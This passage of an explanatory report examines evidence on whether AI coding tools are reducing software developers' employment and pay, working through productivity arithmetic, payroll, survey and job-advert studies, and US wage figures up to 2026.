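| The same gain, and demand rises by 25% | 125 ÷ 1.25 | 100 | None |
| 25% gain on 30% of the job, same output | 70 + 30 ÷ 1.25 | 94 | 6% |
| 25% gain across the whole job, and demand falls by 10% | 90 ÷ 1.25 | 72 | 28% |
| 25% gain on 30% of the job, and demand falls by 10% | 0.9 × 94 | About 85 | 15% |

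Most announcements understate how much the possible reduction in staff depends on the share of a developer's job spent coding. If that share is 30%, a company with 100 developers would still need 70 of them even if AI made coding instantaneous. It could cut more only if AI also sped up planning, review, testing and talking to customers.

In a slump, weak demand and AI can both contribute to the same layoff. Suppose demand falls 10% at a company with 100 developers while AI makes each developer 25% more productive. Weak demand alone would eliminate ten jobs and AI alone would eliminate 20. Together they eliminate 28 rather than 30, because AI saves no labor on work the company no longer needs. If the company attributes all 28 cuts to AI, it exaggerates but names the larger cause. If AI provides the same speedup on only 30% of the work, it would eliminate six jobs alone and about 15 in combination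 with weak demand. Attributing those cuts to AI would hide the larger effect of weak demand.

A company with a long list of wanted features can use all the extra capacity that AI gives its developers, but in a slump it may have nothing profitable to build with that capacity.

Small productivity gains are hard to turn into job cuts. A 6% time saving is about half an hour in an eight-hour day. Across a team of five, that adds up to less than a third of one person's time, and the team may still need all five people to cover holidays, emergencies and specialised parts of the code. A large company can merge teams to combine these savings, but reorganising takes time, and the company can lose people who know how the software works.

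### Which stated gains were plausible, and when

For most of 2025, a company could plausibly have claimed that its developers completed 10% to 25% more tasks with AI, especially on new code, but not that a whole engineering department had doubled its output. The company that He and colleagues studied had generous budgets and an explicit target, and it did not get close to doubling its output until April 2026. A company that claimed any gain for experienced developers on mature projects in early 2025 needed evidence, given METR's first trial.

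If AI makes developers 25% more productive at 30% to 50% of their work, a company could cut 6% to 10% of them and keep output constant. Companies that dismissed a quarter of their developers in 2025 and said AI had already taken over the work were therefore probably leaving out another reason, such as weak demand or an expectation that AI tools would improve. Small teams whose work suited AI unusually well could be exceptions.

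By late 2026, a gain of about 50% in code changes per developer is credible for a well-equipped software company, as is a doubling for heavy users or new products. The models have improved since the period He and colleagues studied. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress has become harder to measure, so workplace studies are likely to lag further behind the tools.

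If a 50% gain carried through to finished software, a company could produce the same amount with a third fewer developers. If review and planning limited the gain to 30%, as in the release figures, it would need 23% fewer. At some software companies, AI could plausibly already be doing enough of the work to account for cuts of that size, though no published workplace study has yet followed a company through one. To halve its staff and maintain its output, a company would have to double productivity across the whole job, including deciding what to build. Claims of eightfold or tenfold gains usually refer to lines of code or selected tasks, so they are a poor guide to how many people a company needs.

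Critics can no longer cite the 19% slowdown to dismiss a company's claim that AI lets it employ fewer developers, but the newer studies do not prove that claim for any particular company either. A company that dismissed a fifth of its developers in November 2026 and attributed the cut to AI could support the claim with earlier records showing that the same teams were finishing more features, that changes were not accumulating in review, and that serious faults had not increased. It would also have to show that it had no profitable use for the extra capacity, which depends on its market rather than on AI.

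## What employment and vacancy data show

If AI lets software companies produce the same amount with a quarter fewer developers, employment figures should eventually show it. So far, they show a slowdown in hiring more than widespread layoffs. At the start of 2026, the United States still had more programming jobs than when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but growth had been much slower than before. Employers were also hiring fewer young people for jobs that AI can partly do. Economists disagree about how much of this AI caused.

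### What each kind of data leaves out

| Source | What it records | What it misses about developers |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll records | Whom each employer pays, with age and job title | Freelancers, foreign contractors and most very small firms |
| Household surveys | Whether people work, and in which occupation | Small groups, such as developers aged 22 to 25 |
| Job adverts | Positions that employers say they want to fill | Whether the employer hired anyone |
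| Online profiles | The job histories that people publish | People with no profile or an outdated one |

The best-known payroll study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample is large enough to follow young programmers, but few of its firms have under ten employees, and it excludes firms founded after January 2021. About 30% of the records had no job title, and the researchers filled the gaps where they could from the same person's other records.

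None of these sources records whether AI does any of a person's work, so researchers rank occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of the work AI could do or speed up. One common measure comes from asking GPT-4 to rate the tasks in each occupation. Another counts how often people ask Anthropic's Claude for help with those tasks. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) found that the two measures agree on only about half of the jobs in the most exposed fifth. But both place more than 98% of programming jobs in that fifth, so the disagreement matters less for developers than for most workers.

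Researchers then compare exposed and less exposed jobs before and after a date, usually ChatGPT's release. In the ADP sample, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10% in the other occupations. Young employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). This gap measures the effect of AI only if both groups of jobs would otherwise have grown at the same rate, and most of the dispute is about that assumption.

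### The gap among young workers

The 19% gap applies only to the youngest workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by 4%, compared with 6% across the sample. The gap for young workers had been 15% in July 2025. Earlier versions of the study used a different calculation for their headline figures of 13% and 16%, so comparing 13% with 19% overstates the increase.

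Young people's employment fell most in occupations where Claude users mainly hand over whole tasks, and did not fall in the same way where they mainly use Claude to help with their own work. This difference is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because a general slump in office work would not obviously produce it.

The gap also remains when the researchers leave out technology firms or computer occupations, so the technology industry's over-hiring and the 2022 tax change on software development cannot explain the whole pattern. They could still explain much of what happened to developers, whose earlier hiring boom was the largest.

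Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, and something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen 18 percentage points behind that in the least exposed fifth. When they allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halved to 9 points and was only marginally significant. In their other sample, the same adjustment shrank the gap from 19 points to 6, which was no longer significant.

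But education may be part of how AI affects jobs, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. Data on workers without degrees also provide some evidence against the rival explanation. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025), since updated with figures for early 2026, ranks occupations by how much their exposure rose as AI improved. Among people under 30, employment grew by 3% in the occupations where exposure rose least and fell by about 9% in the quarter of occupations where it rose most. For those without a bachelor's degree, the fall was about 15%.

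The gap may be this large only among ADP's customers. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the ADP data but a statistically insignificant 2 points in the American Community Survey, a government survey much larger than the monthly one. The two sources differ mostly in education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, where many developers work, they nearly match, at 23 and 21 points.

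### Fewer junior hires at firms that adopt AI

A firm can employ many people in exposed occupations without using any AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025, updated May 2026), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, therefore compared firms that adopted generative AI with firms that did not. They searched nearly 200 million American job adverts for terms such as "ChatGPT" and used a language model to pick out those that sought someone to build generative AI into the firm's work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had posted at least one such advert. These adopters made up less than 4% of the firms in the sample but 16% of its employment. The researchers counted junior and senior staff at each firm from online profiles, mainly on LinkedIn.

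Junior employment at firms that adopted AI moved in parallel with junior employment at other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then fell behind at the adopters, by about 9% after six quarters, while senior employment showed no such break. Comparing junior with senior staff within the same firm and quarter gave about the same result. That comparison removes the effect of anything that affects a whole firm equally, such as a lost customer or more expensive loans.

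The change came from reduced hiring. After the start of 2023, junior hiring at adopters fell by 4.0 people per quarter relative to other firms, while junior departures fell by 1.1. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe this as a fall in junior hiring of about 80%, but they divide by an average of 5.06 hires that appears to cover all firms, most of them small. Adopters hired about 30 people per quarter on average, roughly half of them junior, so the fall at those firms was probably closer to 25%.

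The adverts give some idea of why. At adopting firms, tasks AI can do became less common in adverts for junior jobs after ChatGPT's release, but not in adverts for senior ones. This difference is based on fewer than 1,000 firms and is only marginally statistically significant in some versions of the test.

The weakest part of this evidence is the timing, because junior employment began to fall behind in the first quarter of 2023, when AI could not do a junior developer's job and most of these firms had not yet posted the advert that marks them as adopters. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that ChatGPT changed what managers expected, so they stopped hiring for work they thought AI would soon take over. That would be an anticipatory cut made through hiring, and they note that the fall may prove temporary if managers expected too much. They cannot test this explanation directly. In a second comparison,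 which measures time from each firm's own first advert, there is no significant gap before the advert and a fall of 8% after eight quarters. But this comparison assumes that firms adopted AI when they posted the advert, and some may have started using it earlier or much later.

### Slower growth in programming jobs

Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve, used the government's monthly household survey to study developers of all ages. They defined "coders" as everyone in occupations that rely heavily on programming, about 5.7 million people in late 2022. The number of coders grew by almost 5% a year before ChatGPT's release. Afterwards it grew by about 1% a year, and it stopped growing in the industries that employ the most coders.

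Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would have been if each industry had kept the same mix of jobs, in order to separate a shock to coders from a shock to their industries. Suppose an industry has 100,000 staff, of whom 40,000 are coders, and it cuts 10% of its staff because customers spend less. If employers cut all types of job by the same proportion, 36,000 coders remain. If only 34,000 remain, something specific to coders must explain the other 2,000 lost jobs.

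By this measure, employment of coders was already growing about one percentage point a year more slowly than employment in their industries before ChatGPT, and the gap widened to about four points a year afterwards. Without the extra three points, there would have been roughly 500,000 more coding jobs after three years. Crane and Soto do not conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs from the economy, because many of the people who would have held those jobs will have found other work, sometimes in jobs that use their programming skills.

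Over-hiring fits the industry-wide part of the slowdown well. By mid-2025, total employment in the coder-heavy industries was roughly in line with their pre-pandemic growth trend, so the technology slump looks like a return to it. The shift away from coders within those industries needs another explanation, and AI is an obvious candidate.

AI is not the only possible explanation. The calculation assumes that industries grow and shrink without changing their mix of jobs. If software companies hired too many developers in particular in 2021 and later cut those jobs, or moved programming work to India, the result would look like a shock to coders. The 2022 tax change also raised the cost of developers more than that of salespeople, although Crane and Soto found that coders fell behind even in industries that employ few of them, where the tax change should have mattered less. Their result also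 depends on which occupations count as coding. When they made the group about a quarter larger or smaller, nearly all the estimates still pointed to a slowdown, but about half were no longer statistically significant.

### Studies that find little effect

The Budget Lab at Yale University regularly checks whether the mix of occupations in the United States is changing unusually fast. beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) reproduced the lab's first findings. The mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but this had begun before AI was widely used, and exposure to AI had no visible relationship with employment or unemployment. According to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*, the lab still held this view in mid-2026 and compared the pace of change with the spread of computers in the 1980s and the internet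 in the 1990s.

This is good evidence against mass displacement, but the test could easily miss what has happened to developers. Even if all 500,000 of Crane and Soto's missing coders had moved to other occupations, they would be only 0.3% of American workers. Oxford Economics' January 2026 test, which looked for faster growth in output per worker, has the same limitation. Producing the same output without those 500,000 people would raise output per worker by only about 0.3% over three years.

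Job adverts have also shown little effect from AI overall. In *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, a Federal Reserve note from March, Liu and Webber (2026) studied more than a million firms from September 2023 to November 2025. They found no reduction in adverts after AI use rose in a firm's industry, or after the firm itself began asking applicants for AI skills. If anything, adoption was associated with a tiny increase, about 0.1% or less for a typical firm in 2025.

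Hosseini and Lichtinger, by contrast, found that adopters' total adverts fell after the start of 2023. The two results may be compatible, since Liu and Webber would miss a drop before September 2023. They also counted firms that asked for any machine-learning skills, and many of those firms were probably expanding. And they looked only at total adverts, so a firm that advertised for ten fewer junior developers and ten more salespeople would show no change.

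Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York separated job adverts by occupation in *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?*, published on the bank's blog Liberty Street Economics (2026). They found little sign that adverts for occupations exposed to AI had fallen more than others since late 2022. A policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) similarly concluded that the labour market was softening broadly, while employment in highly exposed occupations was fairly stable.

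Most of these studies pool workers of all ages, but the strongest evidence of an effect concerns people early in their careers. Studies from other countries show the same split. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a Danish study that found no discernible link between AI and total employment, and a British study that found firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, particularly for junior positions.

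### Whether the slump came before the tools

The best argument against blaming AI for developers' difficulties is that demand for developers collapsed before AI could do much of their work. Indeed's index of job adverts for software developers is set at 100 in February 2020. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025) noted that no other field had such a large boom and bust. The recent figures in the table come from *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, a series on FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service.

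| Date | Developer adverts | What AI coding tools could do |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Above 200 | Complete lines and short functions |
| February 2025 | 66 | Still slowed experienced developers in METR's first trial |
| December 2025 | 67 | Probably gave a modest speed-up in METR's second trial |
| May 2026 | 72 | Helped one company double its code changes per developer |

Job adverts fell by more than half during 2022 and 2023 and then levelled off. Interest rates and over-hiring explain that fall much better than AI does. In late 2025, Laura Ullrich of the Hiring Lab, Indeed's research arm, still partly blamed overstaffing from the post-pandemic boom, CIO Dive reported.

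Adverts for developers rose by 9% between February 2025 and May 2026, even as AI tools improved greatly. This recovery is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is simply replacing developers. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, software jobs also became a larger share of all adverts in most of the big economies it studied, apart from Germany and France. One explanation, from an April report by researchers at Boston University's Technology & Policy Research Initiative (TPRI, 2026), is that AI makes software cheaper and better, and developer employment can grow if customers respond by ordering much more of it.

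AI may still have affected demand for developers. In June 2026, job adverts for developers were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, while adverts for all jobs were about back to theirs. The recovery might have been stronger without AI. The total number of adverts can also hide a shift from junior to senior positions, which the payroll and profile data would suggest.

Crane and Soto found that employment of coders began to fall clearly behind overall employment in their industries only in mid-2024, when job adverts had already stopped falling. Their formal test dated the change to June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, but they suspect that the test failed to separate the end of the pandemic from a later change.

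In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) answered critics who attributed the gap among young workers to interest rates. Jobs sensitive to interest rates, such as construction jobs, tend to have low AI exposure, so higher rates should have hurt the less exposed group more. In the later August paper, adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates left the 18-point gap almost unchanged. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked.

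This reply is useful but incomplete, because the sensitivity estimates predate 2020 and mostly reflect goods-producing industries. They may not capture how the events of 2022 affected a software company that depended on cheap venture capital. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested the same idea on firms and found that, after unexpected interest rate changes between 2015 and 2021, later adopters of AI had not cut junior staff more than other firms. But none of those changes resembled the steep rise that began in 2022.

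A stricter test compares jobs that are more and less exposed to AI within the same firm. If a company halves all its hiring because loans are expensive, both groups shrink together, and the test shows an effect only if the company cuts the more exposed jobs more deeply. With this control, the decline for young workers became significant only in 2024, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues accepted that the earlier falls were at least partly due to other causes. The control has limits, since a firm short of money may cut junior developers first because they take time to train. In the August version, these estimates still pointed in the same direction, but their precision varied and they had proved sensitive to how the researchers processed the data.

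Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs during the early pandemic, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed that rise and were complete by November 2022. The other 17 took relative employment below its 2018 and 2019 level, which would not be expected if firms were only correcting their pandemic hiring.

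Remote work is harder to rule out as an alternative explanation for weak hiring of junior developers. Managers may find it difficult to train beginners from a distance, and jobs that people can do from home are often also exposed to AI. Other economists, using online profiles and job adverts, found that the link between AI and junior hiring was much weaker once they accounted for remote work. In the ADP data the link mostly remained, and it also appeared in exposed jobs that people cannot easily do from home, such as bank teller. Remote work is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern for all young workers, but it could still matter for programmers, who can easily work from home.

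The timing suggests that over-hiring and interest rates were the main causes of the slump in 2022 and 2023, and that AI plausibly contributed from about 2024. It is weak evidence about layoffs in late 2026, when AI tools were far better.

### Saving labour without a layoff

A company that needs fewer developers can shrink its staff without layoffs by replacing only some of those who leave. If it has 1,000 developers, loses a tenth of them each year and replaces half of those, it will have 950 after one year and about 857 after three, a reduction of 14%. It will have filed no WARN notice and announced no job cuts for Challenger, Gray & Christmas to count. The people affected are those it would otherwise have hired, and most of them will never know that the jobs would have existed.

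The evidence suggests that employment has so far adjusted mainly through reduced hiring. In the ADP data, the rate at which young workers left or lost exposed jobs had fallen from its pre-2022 level by at least as much as in less exposed jobs. If employers had been replacing their existing young staff, the rate should have fallen less or risen. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found fewer departures at firms that adopted AI. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment claims that found tentative signs of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

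Slowing hiring appeals to managers who are unsure about AI because, if the tools disappoint, the company can start recruiting again without having paid severance or lost people who know its software. Crane and Soto point out that a firm expecting AI to replace labour soon may freeze hiring before its productivity rises. Less hiring therefore doesn't prove that AI is already doing the work, any more than layoffs do.

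Weaker employment among young workers in AI-exposed jobs can also have nothing to do with AI. In a "low-hire, low-fire" market, young people suffer most because they need to be hired, while older workers can stay where they are. Exposed jobs could look worse simply because more of their recruits arrive after college, at 22 or later, just as hiring slows. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree and among 18-to-21-year-olds, although the younger group is small and its figures are erratic.

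The same market, in which few people resign, may lead some companies to lay people off. If a company wants to cut its developer headcount by 10% but only 5% leave each year, it can either leave posts empty for about two years or dismiss the other 5%. A layoff in 2026 can therefore reflect a lack of resignations as well as a new AI tool or a fall in sales.

Lisa Simon of Revelio Labs argued that AI may be reducing jobs even where companies falsely blame it for layoffs, because companies can save labour without dismissing anyone. Evidence that AI reduces hiring does not show that those layoffs were caused by AI.

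### Why national figures cannot judge one firm

National developer employment can hold steady even when companies truthfully attribute layoffs to AI, so steady employment doesn't prove AI washing (falsely blaming AI for layoffs). For example, in an industry of 100 software companies with 1,000 developers each, five companies might each lay off 200 developers because AI agents now do their work, and say so. If the other 95 companies are growing and hire 1,000 developers between them, total developer employment doesn't change.

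In another version, AI allows each of the 95 companies to leave 50 positions empty, which removes 4,750 jobs without any announcement. The other five lose customers, dismiss 200 developers each and blame AI. Developer employment falls by almost 6%, mostly because of AI, but all five announcements are false.

National figures are more useful for judging how plausible a type of claim is. If a company said in 2023 that AI had replaced its senior engineers, it was describing something that hardly appears in these data. A company that stopped recruiting graduates in 2025 and cited AI was doing what many similar firms did, but it may have been copying them or saving money.

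Researchers could learn more by tracking the companies that blamed AI for layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot identify those companies because ADP conceals its customers' names. Online profiles do name employers, so a comparison like Hosseini and Lichtinger's could show whether these companies later left AI-exposed jobs empty or refilled them under new titles or in other countries.

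## What has happened to developer pay

With fewer openings, developers have less power to ask for more money, and official figures show that by May 2025 their pay had risen only about as fast as prices. Researchers can measure pay using wage surveys, payrolls and job adverts. To test whether employers have used talk of AI to hold pay down, they also need to know what employers said when they set it, and employers seldom publish that.

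### Official figures for the United States

The median American software developer earned $135,980 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The table compares the bureau's 2025 figures, taken from officeblues, with its 2024 figures, taken from *Software Developers salary*. Both sites repost official data. Consumer prices rose by about 2.4% between the two surveys.

| US software developers | May 2024 | May 2025 | Change | After inflation |
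|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter earn less than | $103,050 | $105,210 | +2.1% | −0.3% |
| Median | $133,080 | $135,980 | +2.2% | −0.2% |
| A quarter earn more than | $169,000 | $171,980 | +1.8% | −0.6% |
| A tenth earn more than | $211,450 | $214,670 | +1.5% | −0.8% |
| Mean | $144,570 | $148,100 | +2.4% | +0.1% |

Average developer pay has barely changed after inflation. The mean was $132,930 in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT's release, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software developers was the largest computer and mathematical occupation in May 2022* (2023). It rose by 11.4% over the next three years while prices rose by about 10%, so the average developer could buy slightly more. But the average for all American workers rose by 12.7%, to $69,770, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), so developers' pay fell slightly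 relative to other workers' pay.

The survey is slow to show changes in pay because each year's figures draw on three years of responses. It also leaves out share grants, and its newest figures predate the AI agents of 2026.

Computer programmers, whom the government counts separately from software developers, have done worse than developers. Programmers mostly write code to someone else's design, the part of the work that AI does best. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, calculated that programmers' real pay fell 6.1% between 2022 and 2024 and their number fell 17%. Software developers' real pay rose 1.3% and their number rose 8%. AI may have contributed to the difference, but programmer jobs had been disappearing for many years before ChatGPT, partly because employers had started calling similar staff developers.

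Inflation also lets employers reduce real pay without cutting salaries. US inflation was a little under 4% in the autumn of 2026, so a developer whose $150,000 salary stayed frozen for a year lost about $5,400 in purchasing power. Real wages and salaries across the United States fell 0.4% in the year to June 2026, according to ifeng Tech's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a Chinese report on a CNBC article. A small real loss for developers therefore doesn't suggest an AI effect unless it exceeds the loss in comparable jobs.

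### Why average pay can rise when nobody gets a raise

Suppose a company employs ten junior developers at $90,000 and ten senior ones at $170,000, for an average salary of $130,000. Five juniors leave and the company does not replace them. The average rises by about 10%, to about $143,000, although nobody got a raise. If the company also cut everyone's salary by 5%, the average would still be 4.7% higher than at the start.

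Employers have cut back mainly on hiring junior developers, which makes rising average pay in job adverts hard to interpret. Tech Times UK's *AI Is Cutting Jobs While AI-Exposed Pay Rises* (2026) reported that advertised pay in AI-exposed roles had risen by 46% since 2021, well ahead of inflation in Britain or the United States, with experienced workers gaining most. If employers advertise fewer junior posts, part of that rise reflects a change in the mix of jobs rather than better offers for the same jobs.

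Start-ups present the same difficulty. Carta's *State of Startup Compensation H2 2025* found that median pay began to grow as teams shrank. Companies that had reached a fourth large funding round (Series D) averaged 131 employees in 2025, 29% below the 2023 peak. Carta attributes the pay growth to companies having more money for each person who remains. The companies may also have kept or recruited more senior people.

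Researchers can reduce the problem by following people who stay in the same job, or by comparing new recruits with similar experience. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll data to follow people who stayed in the same job and to compare new hires by age. After ChatGPT's release, salaries grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older developers, though the gap narrowed towards June 2026. The economists suspect that firms had mostly stopped hiring the lower-paid juniors, which would raise the average salary of those left. Starting pay would also rise if fewer young people wanted to become developers, so the faster growth does not show that young developers' prospects had improved.

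### Salary and share grants

At large technology companies, shares can make up much of a developer's pay. The median American software engineer received about $190,000 in salary, bonus and shares in 2025, according to figures from the pay site Levels.fyi in AlgeriaTech's *The AI Premium Is Real*. The median was $215,000 at Microsoft, $288,000 at Google and $555,000 at OpenAI, compared with roughly $134,000 to $175,000 at start-ups and mid-sized companies. Pay reports to Levels.fyi are voluntary, and staff of well-known technology companies are more likely to submit them, so these figures describe the top of the market better than the middle.

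A fall in the share price can also reduce a developer's pay without any decision about that developer. Someone with a $200,000 salary and $100,000 a year in shares loses 11% of total pay if the share price falls by a third. The 2026 sell-off in software shares will have cut many developers' pay in this way. An employer that then grants fewer shares lowers pay again, and neither the official survey nor the payroll data would record it.

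### What studies of AI exposure find

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) found some of the clearest signs of falling pay. It studied American industries that rely on office work, including software, finance and professional services, and compared jobs at the 90th percentile of AI exposure with jobs at the 10th, before and after ChatGPT's release. By 2025, median pay in the more exposed jobs had fallen 4.9% relative to the less exposed jobs in official data, with no detectable fall in employment. By the first half of 2026, advertised pay had fallen 8.7% and starting pay 10.8% on the same comparison.

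These are relative falls after inflation. If starting pay rises by 12% in one job and not at all in another, pay in the second has fallen by almost 11% relative to the first, even though no employer has cut an offer.

Starting pay fell by 7.5% for junior positions and 3.2% for mid-level ones. For senior positions, the fall was too small to distinguish from zero. Among juniors, the fall was, if anything, largest for those over 40, so rank seems to matter more than youth. Averaged over the years since ChatGPT's release, starting pay fell by about 8% in the information industry, which includes software publishers, and by 4% in professional services, which include firms that write software for clients. Changes in who got hired explain little of the decline, since adjusting for new recruits' experience reduced the average fall across all the industries only from 5.8% to about 5.5%.

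The size of the effect is less certain. Revelio Labs estimates starting pay with a model that combines adverts, visa applications and what people report online. Advertised pay is a more direct measure, but California and Washington began requiring most employers to state pay in adverts in January 2023, which changed the set of adverts with pay just as the post-ChatGPT period began. In the official data, the average fall is 4.6% with the weights that Azar and colleagues used to make exposed and less exposed jobs more comparable, but about 1.3% without them. *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025), an earlier version that compared whole firms, found nearly equal falls in starting pay for junior and mid-level staff, at 6.3% and 5.9%.

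Using payroll records, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between jobs more and less exposed to AI, and concluded that firms were adjusting employment rather than pay. Among people who stayed with their employer, real pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs, but the differences were small compared with the gap in young people's employment. Starting pay for young recruits had no obvious relationship with exposure, and for older recruits it rose slightly faster in exposed jobs.

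The two teams made somewhat different comparisons. Brynjolfsson and colleagues observed the salaries employers actually paid, but not bonuses or shares, and their pay figures cover many industries. Azar and colleagues compared jobs within the same firm and year, so high pay at a firm with many exposed jobs could not mask a relative fall in pay for those jobs. A modest fall in starting pay for junior office jobs is therefore plausible, but 10.8% is a poor estimate of how much pay the average developer has lost.

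The widely quoted finding by Edlich and Slok, two researchers at the investment firm Apollo, is even less informative about developers. Drawing on records of how people use Anthropic's Claude, they found that real pay in occupations heavily exposed to AI fell 6.7% behind pay in other occupations after 2022. Only 11 occupations counted as heavily exposed, including computer programmers and software testers. Software developers scored 0.29, below the threshold of 0.5, so they were in the comparison group.

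The result also depends on that threshold. At 0.4 the fall is 1.9%, and at 0.6 it is 1.7% and not statistically significant. Edlich and Slok interpret the pattern as a stronger effect in more exposed occupations, but if that were so, the highest threshold should have produced the largest fall. Their own list of occupations also shows that between 2022 and 2024, real pay fell by an average of 0.9% in the 11 occupations and rose by 0.4% across all 321, a gap of only 1.3 points. The 6.7% estimate compares average pay in 2015 to 2022 with average pay in 2023 to 2025, so it may include a decline that began before ChatGPT.

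Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute objected, according to ifeng Tech, that if AI makes software cheaper, customers can spend the savings elsewhere and raise pay in other jobs. Developers' pay would then fall behind partly because other workers' pay had risen.

### Education, experience and falling expertise

AI may change what employers pay for without changing average pay much. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) uses a US household survey up to June 2026 to compare the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, including software development, with the least exposed. Before ChatGPT, each extra year of schooling went with about 7.5% more pay in the most exposed jobs. That return then fell by 0.55 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs. For four years of college, this would shrink the pay advantage from about 35% to 32%.

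An extra year of experience became worth about 0.26 points more to someone three years into a career and 0.12 points less to someone with 25 years behind them. Levy Yeyati and colleagues suggest that AI makes textbook knowledge easy to get, which makes practical judgment more valuable but some old routines obsolete. They acknowledge that the early gain could have another cause. If employers now hire only the strongest young applicants, workers with a few years' experience will look better paid even if employers value experience no more than before. The least exposed jobs, such as waiting tables and driving trucks, are also an imperfect guide to how developers' pay would have changed without AI.

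Other researchers found rising pay. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) compared highly exposed occupations with a mix of less exposed ones, weighted to resemble them before ChatGPT's release, and found that earnings rose in the exposed group. The Dallas Fed reported in early 2026 that pay was rising in exposed occupations that reward experience. Both results could hold even if starting pay for juniors is weak, and a shift towards senior staff could account for part of the increase.

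David Autor and Neil Thompson of MIT offer an explanation for why pay and employment don't always move together. ifeng Tech reports that over 40 years, the number of accounting clerks fell by 32% while their pay rose by 39%, and the number of stock clerks grew by 175% while their pay fell by 13%. Computers took over the simpler part of the accounting clerks' work, leaving work that needed more expertise, but they made the stock clerks' job easier to learn. Similarly, there may be fewer developers on higher pay if AI takes over routine coding, or more on lower pay if it lets people with little training build good software.

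### Evidence from other countries and from freelancers

Danish data provide strong evidence that early chatbot use had little effect on individual workers' pay. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, to official pay records. Their first results, published in 2025, ruled out average effects on earnings larger than 1% in either direction. But they compared chatbot users with non-users, so they could have missed a fall in pay that affected everyone in an occupation, and their data predate coding agents.

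*Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) found that the pay gain associated with AI exposure was smaller for more educated workers. The researchers argue that AI acts more as a substitute for the most educated, whose skills include programming, translation and writing, and erodes their bargaining power. They inferred this from wages and did not observe any bargaining.

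Freelancers' pay can change faster than employees' salaries because freelancers agree a new price for each job. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) summarises research on the freelancing site Upwork, where workers in the most affected occupations lost 2% of their orders and 5% of their pay after ChatGPT's release. Employees' salaries may fall later, or they may fall less because firms are reluctant to cut existing pay.

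### Higher pay for AI skills

Estimates of the pay premium for AI skills vary widely, and they are smaller when the people compared are more alike. Smith (2026) cites an analysis by the consulting firm PwC that found a 62% premium for roles that ask for AI skills by name, but those roles may also be more senior or at richer companies. The pay-data company Ravio, quoted in Hakia's *Software Developer Salaries 2026*, found that AI engineers were paid 12% more than other software engineers at equivalent levels. Azar and colleagues compared new recruits in the same occupation, firm and city, and found that starting pay was 8% to 9% higher for those who listed generative AI skills on their profiles.

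Even 8% may not be a reward for the skill itself, since ambitious or able workers may be more likely to list it. Demand is also strong for some specialists outside AI. Hakia also cites estimates from the recruitment firm Motion Recruitment that put pay growth in 2026 at 9.2% for mid-level AI engineers and 8.5% for mid-level developers who work with Salesforce's software.

Pay can fall across a group of workers even if those with AI skills earn a premium. Azar and colleagues found that starting pay fell more in jobs where some workers listed AI skills than in jobs where nobody did. A developer who learns to use agents may earn more than a colleague who doesn't, while both earn less than they would if employers needed more developers.

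### Whether employers have used AI claims to lower pay

There is moderately good evidence that people in jobs exposed to AI have become less able to resist low pay. Azar and colleagues found that direct moves between employers fell by 29% of their earlier rate in highly exposed jobs, relative to less exposed ones. Workers also became less likely to leave over pay. Before ChatGPT, a 1% cut in advertised pay was associated with about 5.2% more departures in the most exposed fifth of jobs, compared with 2.9% more afterwards. At a firm that normally loses 160 people a year, paying 5% less would have led to roughly 41 extra departures before ChatGPT and 24 after.

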